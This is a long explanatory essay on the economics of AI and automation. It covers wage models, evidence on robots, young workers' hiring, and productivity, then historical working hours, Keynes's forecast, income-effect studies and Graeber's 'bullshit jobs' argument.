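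In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek stresses that these outcomes depend on how complex human tasks are and how quickly AI improves. Nobody has measured the complexity of human tasks, and the simulations' timelines of 5 and 20 years come from the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for when AI might match people. The simulations therefore show what could happen under stated assumptions, but not which path is most likely.

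Philip Trammell, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how Korinek and Suh calculate the level at which wages settle. They start with an equation that roughly fits today's economy, then make machines and people increasingly interchangeable while holding one of the equation's other settings fixed. Trammell argues that they had no particular reason for this choice, and that a different one could give a completely different wage.

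Trammell compares adding robots to adding people. Neither has to lower anyone's pay if buildings, tools and everything else grow in proportion. Pay does fall if the robots have to share a fixed supply of land or minerals. It can also fall if investors move their money from tools that help people to factories that need no workers. The same shift would be a problem for Restrepo's zone without AI, since its workers would need tools. The dispute is mainly about whether other resources keep pace with the machines, and economists cannot settle that from theory alone.

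Society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic" if people still do them once machines could. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. Occupations with strong legal or moral protection make up only about 7 per cent of American jobs today, but by Baumol's logic their share of spending would grow as everything else became cheaper.

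### Horses and people

Korinek and Juelfs repeat Leontief's comparison between workers and farm horses, and their wage ceiling explains what happened to the horses. Once a tractor could do a horse's work for less than the cost of feed and stabling, farmers stopped keeping horses for that work. The horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something, since a tractor is not equally superior at every farm task, but that advantage was not worth enough to pay for their feed. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against the idea that comparative advantage alone will protect human workers.

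The comparison with horses fits people less well in other ways, since horses could not retrain, vote or own property. Retraining would not help if machines could do everything, but people could still own machines and land, or vote to tax the owners. Korinek and Juelfs expect that people would then have to live on income from what they own or on public benefits. This income would protect their standard of living, but not their jobs.

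The number of horses in the United States has more than doubled since 1960, to nearly 7 million in 2023, according to the American Horse Council. Most are now used for riding, racing and showing. People keep them because they like horses, and they might go on paying human priests or athletes for a similar reason. But there are still only about a third as many horses as in 1910, while the country has more than three times as many people.

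## What automation has done to employment, wages and productivity

In economic theory, employment and pay can rise or fall as machines spread, so economists have studied places and firms that adopted them. Fair comparisons are hard to find. A town's factories may have lost sales to Chinese imports in the same years they bought robots, and a firm that buys robots may already have expected to grow. Researchers can attribute changes in employment and pay to automation only if some places or firms automated more than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

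### Robots in countries and regions

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, roughly 15 per cent of that growth. They found no significant fall in total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of those hours declined.

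Successful industries might buy more robots, so Graetz and Michaels also predicted each industry's robot use from the share of its 1980 work that robots could later do. This makes it more likely that robots caused the productivity gains. But comparing industries misses jobs that appear or disappear elsewhere in the economy when one industry's products get cheaper.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They used each area's original mix of industries, and how fast the same industries adopted robots in five European countries, to predict how many robots the area would get. Using European adoption rates removes most causes of robot adoption specific to the United States from the prediction. In areas that gained one more robot per thousand workers, the share of the population in work fell by 0.39 percentage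 points and wages fell by 0.77 per cent, relative to other areas.

Gains elsewhere offset some of that loss, because people in other areas save money by buying the cheaper products. Allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The country gained about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the loss came to roughly 400,000 jobs. The national estimates depend on a model of trade between areas, so they are less certain than the local ones. The car industry bought so many of the robots that other problems in car-making towns could also distort the results, though Acemoglu and Restrepo still found job losses when they treated that industry separately.

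In a 2021 paper, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner applied a similar method to Germany between 1994 and 2014 and reached a different result. Areas with more robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many in business services. People who already worked in the factories were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many changed occupation within the same firm. The loss of factory jobs came entirely from fewer openings for young people. Output per worker rose in these areas, while labour's share of income fell.

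It is not clear why the two countries differ. German unions and works councils make dismissals harder, which could explain why existing workers kept their jobs. German manufacturers also export much of what they make, so they could sell more without taking customers from German rivals.

### Why adopting firms grow while their rivals shrink

Studies of individual firms often find that robots create jobs. In a 2021 paper, Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They found that adopting robots raised a firm's output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and increased its employment by about 10 per cent. Firms that did not adopt robots lost many jobs.

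Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found the same split in France, where 598 of 55,390 manufacturing firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The buyers hired more people, but a 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in the firm's employment. Across a whole industry, the same rise was associated with a 1.6 per cent fall in employment.

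An invented example shows how both can happen. Two factories each sell 1,000 tables a year and employ 100 people. Factory A buys robots that cut the labour in each table by 30 per cent, lowers its price and takes many of B's customers:

| | Tables before | Workers before | Tables after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A | 1,000 | 100 | 1,600 | 112 |
| Factory B | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
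| Both | 2,000 | 200 | 2,100 | 162 |

Factories A and B together lost 38 jobs, because customers bought only 5 per cent more tables. A researcher who looked only at A would conclude that the robots created 12 jobs, and one who used B as the comparison would be even further off, with an estimate of 62. A's town loses jobs if B is also there, but gains 12 if B is abroad.

Firm-level studies are also the most open to the objection that firms buy robots because they are already growing. In Spain and France, the firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive than other firms.

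In a 2024 meta-analysis, Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19 of them. They found signs that researchers were more likely to publish results showing negative effects, especially on wages. After they corrected for this, the average effect on both was close to zero. This is good evidence that robots have not caused mass unemployment over the past thirty years. It is less useful for judging local harm, because the average mixes estimates for individual firms with estimates for whole towns.

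### What happened to the telephone operators

Even if total employment holds up, the people whose tasks a machine takes over may not recover. AT&T's conversion to dial telephones is unusually clear evidence on this, because a city's operators lost most of their work on a single day and cities converted in different years. Cities where more young women had jobs did not convert earlier, so the timing was probably unrelated to young women's job prospects.

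*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) uses these differences to study conversions to dialling between 1920 and 1940. Telephone operator had been one of the most common jobs for American women, and dialling eliminated most of these positions. Yet young women who reached working age after their city converted were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts. More of them took clerical jobs and less-skilled service jobs, including some new kinds of work.

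The women who were operators at the time of conversion did much worse. Ten years later, they were more likely than comparable operators elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working. Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women through family trees compiled by genealogists, because women usually changed their surnames when they married and are hard to follow from one census to the next.

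Automation therefore hurt existing workers at AT&T and newcomers in German factories. A dial exchange removed nearly all of a city's operator jobs at once, while a factory that adds robots over several years can reduce its workforce by not replacing people who leave. Offices that adopt software gradually can do the same, so economists looking for early effects of AI have paid special attention to young people.

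### AI and the hiring of young workers

The most widely discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper's main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

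Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. The 19 per cent in the headlines is the gap between these two groups. If both started at 100, the first is now at 89 and the second at 110, and 89 is 19 per cent below 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young people in exposed occupations have lost their jobs.

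By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. (Earlier versions gave figures of 13 and 16 per cent, using a calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.) Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent across all ages, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and base pay has changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people, while employment is flat or rising in those where it mostly helps them.

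The sample of ADP's customers overrepresents large American firms and manufacturers and includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) therefore looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the official unemployment rate.

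In one study, three language models rated how exposed 99,157 small pieces of work were to AI at four stages: before generative AI, with chatbots, with models that reason step by step, and with agents. For each rise of about 12 points in an occupation's exposure, on a 100-point scale, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026, relative to occupations with similar workforces. Twelve points is roughly the gap between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation. Total employment showed no significant change.

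The fall was largest among young people without a degree, at about 9 per cent, while the estimate for young graduates was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Office and administrative occupations accounted for 42 per cent of the overall estimate for the under-30s, and computer and mathematical occupations for 2 per cent. Customer service representatives made up 35 per cent of the young workers lost from the most exposed quarter of occupations. These figures do not fit the popular picture of graduates losing programming jobs to AI. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations rose, but so did unemployment among graduates who had last worked in those occupations.

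As with the payroll data, part of the result comes from growth in less exposed occupations. About two-fifths of the estimate reflects occupations such as nursing, where exposure to AI rose little and the number of young workers held up or grew. An ageing population needs more nurses regardless of AI.

### Did the slowdown begin before ChatGPT?

Critics point out that hiring weakened too early for AI to be the cause. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better, according to a research review by Brookings, which also reports that Morgan Frank and colleagues found a similar early decline. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped.

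In a short summary of their work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall did more than reverse an unusual boom.

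Dominski and colleagues also ran their comparison on the years before generative AI, using three-year periods that ended in late 2021 and 2022. If exposed occupations had already been diverging from others, a gap should have appeared then, but the estimate for workers under 30 was close to zero. The fall was 3 to 5 per cent for periods ending in 2025 and 8 per cent for those ending in 2026. This timing fits the spread of more capable AI, but the 8 per cent figure is based on only two quarters of data.

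Other objections are harder to answer. In the payroll data, the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some of the difference predates ChatGPT. Their estimates that adjust for changes at each firm also became less stable after they improved the data. Remote work is another possible cause, since jobs that people can do from home are often exposed to AI, and firms may prefer not to train beginners remotely. When Dominski and colleagues accounted for the level of remote work and changes in it, the fall among young workers shrank by up to half. They also cite administrative data from Nordic countries that show little effect on young workers.

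The early timing is a strong argument against blaming AI for the weak hiring of 2022 and early 2023, but a much weaker one about 2025 and 2026, when AI was more capable and widely used and the gap was still growing. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for customer service and clerical work, but neither research team claims to have identified it as the cause, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it contributed.

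### Tests of unemployment, layoffs and pay

If AI were already pushing many people out of work, unemployment should have risen faster in the occupations that use it most. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure (their measure of AI use at work) with the 30 per cent who had none. They found no detectable change in the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates since ChatGPT's release.

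Massenkoff and McCrory's null result doesn't rule out a small rise in unemployment, because they calculate that their test could detect only a relative rise of about one percentage point or more. The test would have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 per cent, but not a rise from 3 to 3.5 per cent, which would still affect one exposed worker in 200.

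The test would also miss people who never got a first job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations, and found a barely statistically significant drop of 14 per cent compared with 2022. Those who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to education.

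*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that job advertisements had fallen slightly and job losses had risen slightly in occupations more exposed to generative AI, but neither change was statistically significant. The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out anything close to mass displacement. American workers nevertheless put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent on average, and those who used it at work put it at 25 per cent. Workers may be seeing what AI can do before employers act on it, or repeating what they have read.

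In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the tools appeared, and also used differences in whether employers encouraged chatbots. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

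This study comes closer to identifying a cause than comparisons between exposed and unexposed occupations do, because it records who used the technology. But users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. These figures imply a pay rise of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which is far too small for the study to detect. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents were in general use.

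Managers can report changes that have not yet reached government statistics. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. These forecasts are roughly consistent with one another, but they are still opinions. Employees surveyed for the same paper expected AI to raise employment slightly.

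### Freelancers, call centres and missing office jobs

Firms can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone, so online freelance work should show the effects of AI early. In November 2026 OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a study of how demand on the platform is changing. They reported larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI.

Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) compares postings in the same month and category of work. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related projects, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher. Freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts also worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, so the projects were mostly bigger rather than better paid. The comparison cannot show that AI created the extra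 work, because clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI. It also leaves out projects that clients now do themselves with a chatbot. Both companies involved benefit if people believe that AI creates work.

AI may also be changing which freelancers get work. A study described by UCLA Anderson Review followed nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, and the researchers think AI is making them more interchangeable. If a beginner with AI can produce nearly what an expert can, clients have less reason to pay for experience. In the payroll data, by contrast, experienced employees have done better than beginners. Both can be true because employers also value an experienced person's knowledge of the firm, which a client buying a single logo or article does not need.

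Customer service is one of the main uses of AI, so call centres are a natural place to look for job losses. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Work moving from rich countries to cheaper ones could explain both the early losses and the Philippine growth, so the timing alone does not show how much AI contributed.

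The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reported that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. The 700,000 is a measured decline, but the other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added only if the earlier trend had continued. Higher interest rates or an end to pandemic over-hiring could have broken that trend without AI.

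Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in a typical month, so layoffs blamed on AI are about 0.3 per cent of the total.

Company statements are poor evidence of why firms cut jobs. Brookings warns that blaming AI for layoffs is less embarrassing for a chief executive than admitting to having hired too many people. The count of layoffs also leaves out jobs that firms did not refill, which is how most of the adjustment seems to happen. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs it counted, though people who lost office jobs are unlikely to take those jobs.

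### Productivity and labour's share of income

The best causal evidence on AI is about productivity in particular tasks, because researchers can control who gets the tool or when. In a 2025 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose firm introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, with much larger gains for beginners than for the most skilled agents.

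Automation does not always raise productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Much better tools have since replaced the early-2025 ones they used, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

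US productivity growth has not clearly changed pace. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming was 1.9 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with average growth of 2.1 per cent a year since 1947. Growth was faster than the rate of about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, but some of that improvement came before generative AI. Quarterly figures are also very noisy, and growth from the second quarter to the third was 4.9 per cent at an annual rate.

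Labour's share of income is the part of the value of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, so it falls when productivity grows faster than pay. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8 per cent in American businesses outside farming, the lowest since records began in 1947. It was usually above 60 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century.

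Generative AI cannot have caused most of this fall, which began more than twenty years before ChatGPT. Robots may have contributed, given what happened in French firms and German regions. Economists have also blamed the growth of large firms with high profits, the decline of unions and competition from imports. Employment can be high even when the labour share is low, because the labour share measures how much of income goes to workers rather than how many people work.

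### Slow adoption or small gains?

The weak national figures have two very different explanations. AI may save a lot of labour but have reached little of the economy's work, or it may be widely used and save little. To a first approximation:

overall saving = share of work done with AI × saving on that work

| | Share of work done with AI | Saving on that work | Overall saving now | Overall saving if AI reaches 80% of work |
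|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 5% | 40% | 2% | 32% |
| Small gains | 40% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

National statistics look the same in both rows today, but the future differs enormously.

Acemoglu used a similar formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks within ten years and that this would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives an overall productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent for the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach but read the evidence differently, and their middle estimate was about 0.7 per cent a year, ten times as much.

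Acemoglu's figure is low in large part because he assumed that only 23 per cent of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate. He took that share from an estimate by Svanberg's team for custom vision systems at 2022 and 2023 prices. It is a poor guide to office work with rented language models, so his estimate is probably too low, even before allowing for tasks that AI could not do at all in 2023.

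Better evidence would separate how much people use AI from how much it helps when they do. Researchers could randomly give some teams or firms full access to AI, leave others without it, and follow both for several years. They should measure finished products that customers pay for, since time saved on one task can be lost if a later step is slow. If the gains are large where people use AI heavily, slow adoption is the main reason the overall gains are weak. If even the heaviest users gain little after they have had time to reorganise, the technology itself is limiting the gains.

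Years of follow-up matter because reorganising work around a new technology lowers measured output before raising it, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. A disappointing first year is therefore weak evidence about the long-run effect. Without random assignment, researchers can compare industries that use AI heavily with others to see whether their productivity rises and their prices fall. But well-run firms tend to adopt new tools early, so this comparison would overstate AI's benefits.

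The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Few American employees use AI every day, so most work still involves little of it. Yet even software developers, who use it more than almost anyone, increased their releases by only 30 per cent. That gain would be very large if it spread to the whole economy, but it is a sixth of the gain measured by counting commits.

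## How far working hours have fallen, and why they have not fallen further

A typical job now takes far fewer hours than it once did, which job counts don't show. The average German worker worked about 3,280 hours in 1870, equal to 63 hours a week with no weeks off. In 2024 the average was 1,331 hours.

### Annual hours since 1870

The estimates below for 1870 to 1980 are from Huberman and Minns's *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (2005). Those for 2000 and 2024 are OECD data from a table by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, titled *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026).

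| Country | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,372 | 1,696 | 1,465 | 1,331 |
| Sweden | 3,436 | 2,745 | 2,009 | 1,523 | 1,489 | 1,431 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,045 | 1,696 | 1,542 | 1,491 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,112 | 1,758 | 1,526 | 1,512 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,008 | 1,853 | 1,880 | 1,796 |

Hours per worker fell by 59 per cent in Germany and 42 per cent in the United States. Part of this fall comes from a change in coverage, from full-time production workers before the Second World War to everyone with a job, including part-timers, from 1950. Huberman and Minns tried both methods on Denmark and got results that differed by 17 hours for 1950 and 161 hours for 2000.

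Small differences in working hours between countries mean little, because each country measures hours differently. For 1990, one well-known source reported the same hours for Germans and Americans, while the OECD reported a gap of 300 hours a year.

The decline was uneven. In American manufacturing, the working week shortened from about 69 hours in 1830 to 60 in 1890, according to estimates reported by Robert Whaples. Between 1913 and 1929, the average full-time week in the 14 countries that Huberman and Minns studied fell from 57 hours to 48. Unions had grown, more working men could vote, and the new International Labour Organization was promoting the eight-hour day, while nothing about the machinery of those years explains such a sudden drop.

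### Shorter hours, but more women in paid work

Total hours also depend on how many people have jobs. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without work, averaged about 30 paid hours a week in 1900 and average almost the same today, according to *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026). Women's hours rose by about as much as men's fell.

Many of those women had already been working without pay. In 1900 American women spent over six times as many hours on housework as on paid work, but by 2023 the two were nearly equal, according to the blog post *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*.

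Paid work has declined most among the young and the old. Teenagers went to school instead, and public pensions let older people stop. About a quarter of American men over 64 are in the labour force now, down from 78 per cent in 1880, a figure found by the economic historian Dora Costa. Once Gethin and Saez account for schooling and pensions, a country's income no longer predicts how much its young and old people work.

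Other economists describe the same history as a steady fall in work. Boppart and Krusell (2016) report in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* that paid hours per American aged 14 and over fell by about 0.29 per cent a year between 1900 and 2005, or roughly a quarter in total. The two findings are compatible because this average includes the teenagers and pensioners left out of the figure for people aged 20 to 59.

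Boppart and Krusell doubt that schooling explains much of the fall in working hours, because time spent on it rose by less than two hours a week per person. They also find that changes in the population's age structure had little effect. But their test of this holds each age group's hours fixed, so it cannot detect people retiring earlier.

### Keynes's forecast

Keynes's first prediction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) was that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a century, provided there were no important wars or increases in population. He was right about income, even though there was a world war and the American population nearly tripled. Output per head has since grown more than fourfold in Britain and more than fivefold in the United States.

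The second prediction was a 15-hour week by 2030. British production workers worked 47 hours a week in 1929, or 2,257 hours a year. Working 15 hours a week for 46 weeks would come to 690. Britain is now at 1,512 hours, about halfway between the two, partly because part-time work has grown.

Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs might have no limit. But he expected people to turn to other purposes once they had met their absolute needs, and to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts. A British worker content with the average living standard of 1930 could probably now earn it in well under 15 hours a week. Hardly anyone chooses to, and few employers offer jobs with such short hours.

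Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, blames rising inequality for keeping working hours high. Average income grew as Keynes expected, but the income of a typical family grew much more slowly, so most people could not afford to cut their hours as far as he predicted. This fits recent American history fairly well, but it does not explain why highly paid professionals, who gained most, often work the longest hours.

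### Why higher pay cuts hours so little

A rise in hourly pay affects working time in two opposing ways. Someone who earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week makes $800. If her pay doubles to $40 an hour, she could earn the same $800 in 20 hours. She can afford more free time (the income effect), but each hour off now costs her $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which gives her a reason to work more (the substitution effect). If the two effects cancel out, she still works 40 hours and takes the whole gain as money.

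Historically the income effect has been slightly stronger. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, compiled data on 57 countries and regions back to 1800. They found that when productivity rises by 1 per cent, hours fall by about 0.15 per cent. If the worker's pay keeps doubling and she follows this pattern:

| Hourly pay | Hours a week | Weekly pay |
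|---|---|---|
| $20 | 40 | $800 |
| $40 | 36 | $1,440 |
| $80 | 32.5 | $2,600 |
| $160 | 29.3 | $4,690 |

By the same rule, an eightfold rise in productivity would shorten the 47-hour week of 1929 to about 34 hours. Reaching 15 hours would take about a two-thousandfold rise. That is too far to extrapolate reliably, but the calculation shows that Keynes assumed a much stronger preference for leisure than people have since shown.

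Andreescu and colleagues' description of the same result makes the reduction sound larger. They say that people used 35 to 40 per cent of a 24-fold rise in world productivity to work less. They mean that hours fell by about that percentage, so output per head grew 15-fold instead of 24-fold. People still took most of the gain as goods and services.

Boppart and Krusell show that unchanging tastes could produce this pattern. In their model, people want both goods and free time, and the income effect always slightly outweighs the substitution effect. As a result, hours fall at a constant rate when productivity grows at a constant rate. They put the actual decline across countries at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year, a pace at which hours take around 175 years to halve. They conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but "wildly off" about how much.

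American hours per person have hardly fallen since the Second World War, which led many economists to assume that the income and substitution effects of higher wages cancel out. Boppart and Krusell think the period is an exception, because many more women took jobs, which offset a continuing fall in hours per worker.

Their model fits the long trend, but other explanations could fit it too. Andreescu and colleagues note that most of the reduction came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were strong, and call the link between productivity and hours "political" rather than purely economic. The sudden drop after the First World War supports their view. Still, a union could hardly have won a 48-hour week in an economy too poor to feed people on 48 hours of work. Higher productivity probably made shorter hours possible, and bargaining and law determined when workers got them.

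### Why Americans work more than Europeans

In 2024 the average American worker put in 465 hours more than the average German, or about 58 eight-hour days. Holidays account for much of this gap. In 2000 Germans had 42.5 days of holiday a year and Americans had 20, and Huberman and Minns calculate that this difference explained 45 per cent of the gap in annual hours at the time. They attribute only about 5 per cent to weekly hours and the rest to differences in who works.

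Economists disagree about why Europeans take more time off. Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes were the reason. A high tax on earnings reduces what a worker gains from an extra hour. If the government returns the money through benefits and services, people are not much poorer, so they have little reason to work more to make up the loss. He pointed out that the gap in hours had not existed in the early 1970s.

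Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote instead credited unions and labour regulations for Europeans' shorter hours. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argued that inequality encourages long hours, because a chance of promotion is worth more where the gap between junior and senior salaries is large.

Gethin and Saez tested the tax explanation on a much larger set of countries in their working paper *Global Working Hours*. People in high-tax countries work less, but the link disappears once the analysis accounts for rules on working time and the share of workers with formal contracts. People in countries with the strictest rules, such as France, work about 20 per cent fewer hours than people in countries with none, according to a summary in NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025). Countries with high taxes also tend to have strict rules, so a statistical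 comparison cannot cleanly separate the two effects. But taxes alone seem unlikely to produce a gap made up so largely of holidays.

The difference in days off also long predates modern taxes. Germans had 18 days off a year in 1900, when Americans had five. Huberman and Minns suggest that Americans lived closer to their workplaces, so going to work on an extra day was less of a burden. This explanation is speculative, but the early figures weaken any explanation based on changes since the 1970s.

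Laws and contracts may also set hours that workers would not choose. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) compares the hours Germans work with the hours they want, and estimates that the best working week for Germany would be 37 hours. That is shorter than a standard 40-hour week, but still far more than 15 hours.

### Living without a wage

Most people cannot stop working because they rely mainly on wages to buy what the economy produces. If a robot does the work of ten people, the income from it goes to its owner. Those ten people benefit only if they own part of the robot, the state taxes the owner and gives them some of the money, or competition makes the product cheaper and they still have money to spend.

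The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent, according to Federal Reserve estimates. The median American family had a net worth of $192,900 in 2022, much of it in the family home. Even if the whole sum earned 4 per cent a year, it would bring in only about $7,700 annually.

A lottery prize raises people's income without changing their hourly pay, so it shows how unearned income alone affects work, which economists call the income effect. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used American tax records from 1999 to 2016 to compare winners' earnings before and after they won. For each extra dollar of yearly income from the prize, households cut their earnings by about 50 cents. Richer households cut theirs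 by more. European studies find smaller effects.

Inheritances have a similar but weaker immediate effect, presumably because heirs often expect them and adjust in advance. Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues (2026), in *Inheritance and Labor Supply*, followed 135,150 inheritances and 5,340 lottery wins in the Swiss canton of Bern, both averaging about three times a year's earnings. People cut their earnings about half as much after an inheritance as after a comparable lottery win. Those aged 55 to 64 responded most, and among those aged 60 to 64 the response was entirely early retirement.

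Regular cash payments have had smaller effects. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes an American trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In the September 2025 revision, recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to work than the control group (2 points in the original version) and worked one to two hours less a week. Their yearly income from other sources was about $1,800 lower, or 16 cents for each extra dollar they received. Single parents cut their work more than others, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

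A German trial paid people €1,200 a month for three years. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that recipients neither left the labour market nor significantly reduced their hours.

These trials are a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had a permanent income. Few people would give up a career for three years of payments, and neither sum is enough for a family to live on. Lottery winnings last longer, and winners reduce their work more. If most people received the gains from automation as income from property or the state, hours would probably fall faster than they have when the gains came through higher wages. But even lottery winners, on average, keep doing much of their previous work.

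### Are many jobs pointless?

In a 2013 essay and a 2018 book, *Bullshit Jobs*, the anthropologist David Graeber argued that technology had made a very short working week possible, as Keynes had forecast, but that society had filled the time with pointless jobs. He defined these as jobs so useless or harmful that even the people who do them can't justify them, though they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. His examples included lobbyists, telemarketers, corporate lawyers and many administrators.

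Graeber argued that firms pay people to do nothing useful, even though this lowers their profits, because managers gain status from the number of people under them and because large organisations share out their income for political as much as economic reasons. He also thought that many people regard work as a moral duty, and that the powerful prefer a busy population to one with free time.

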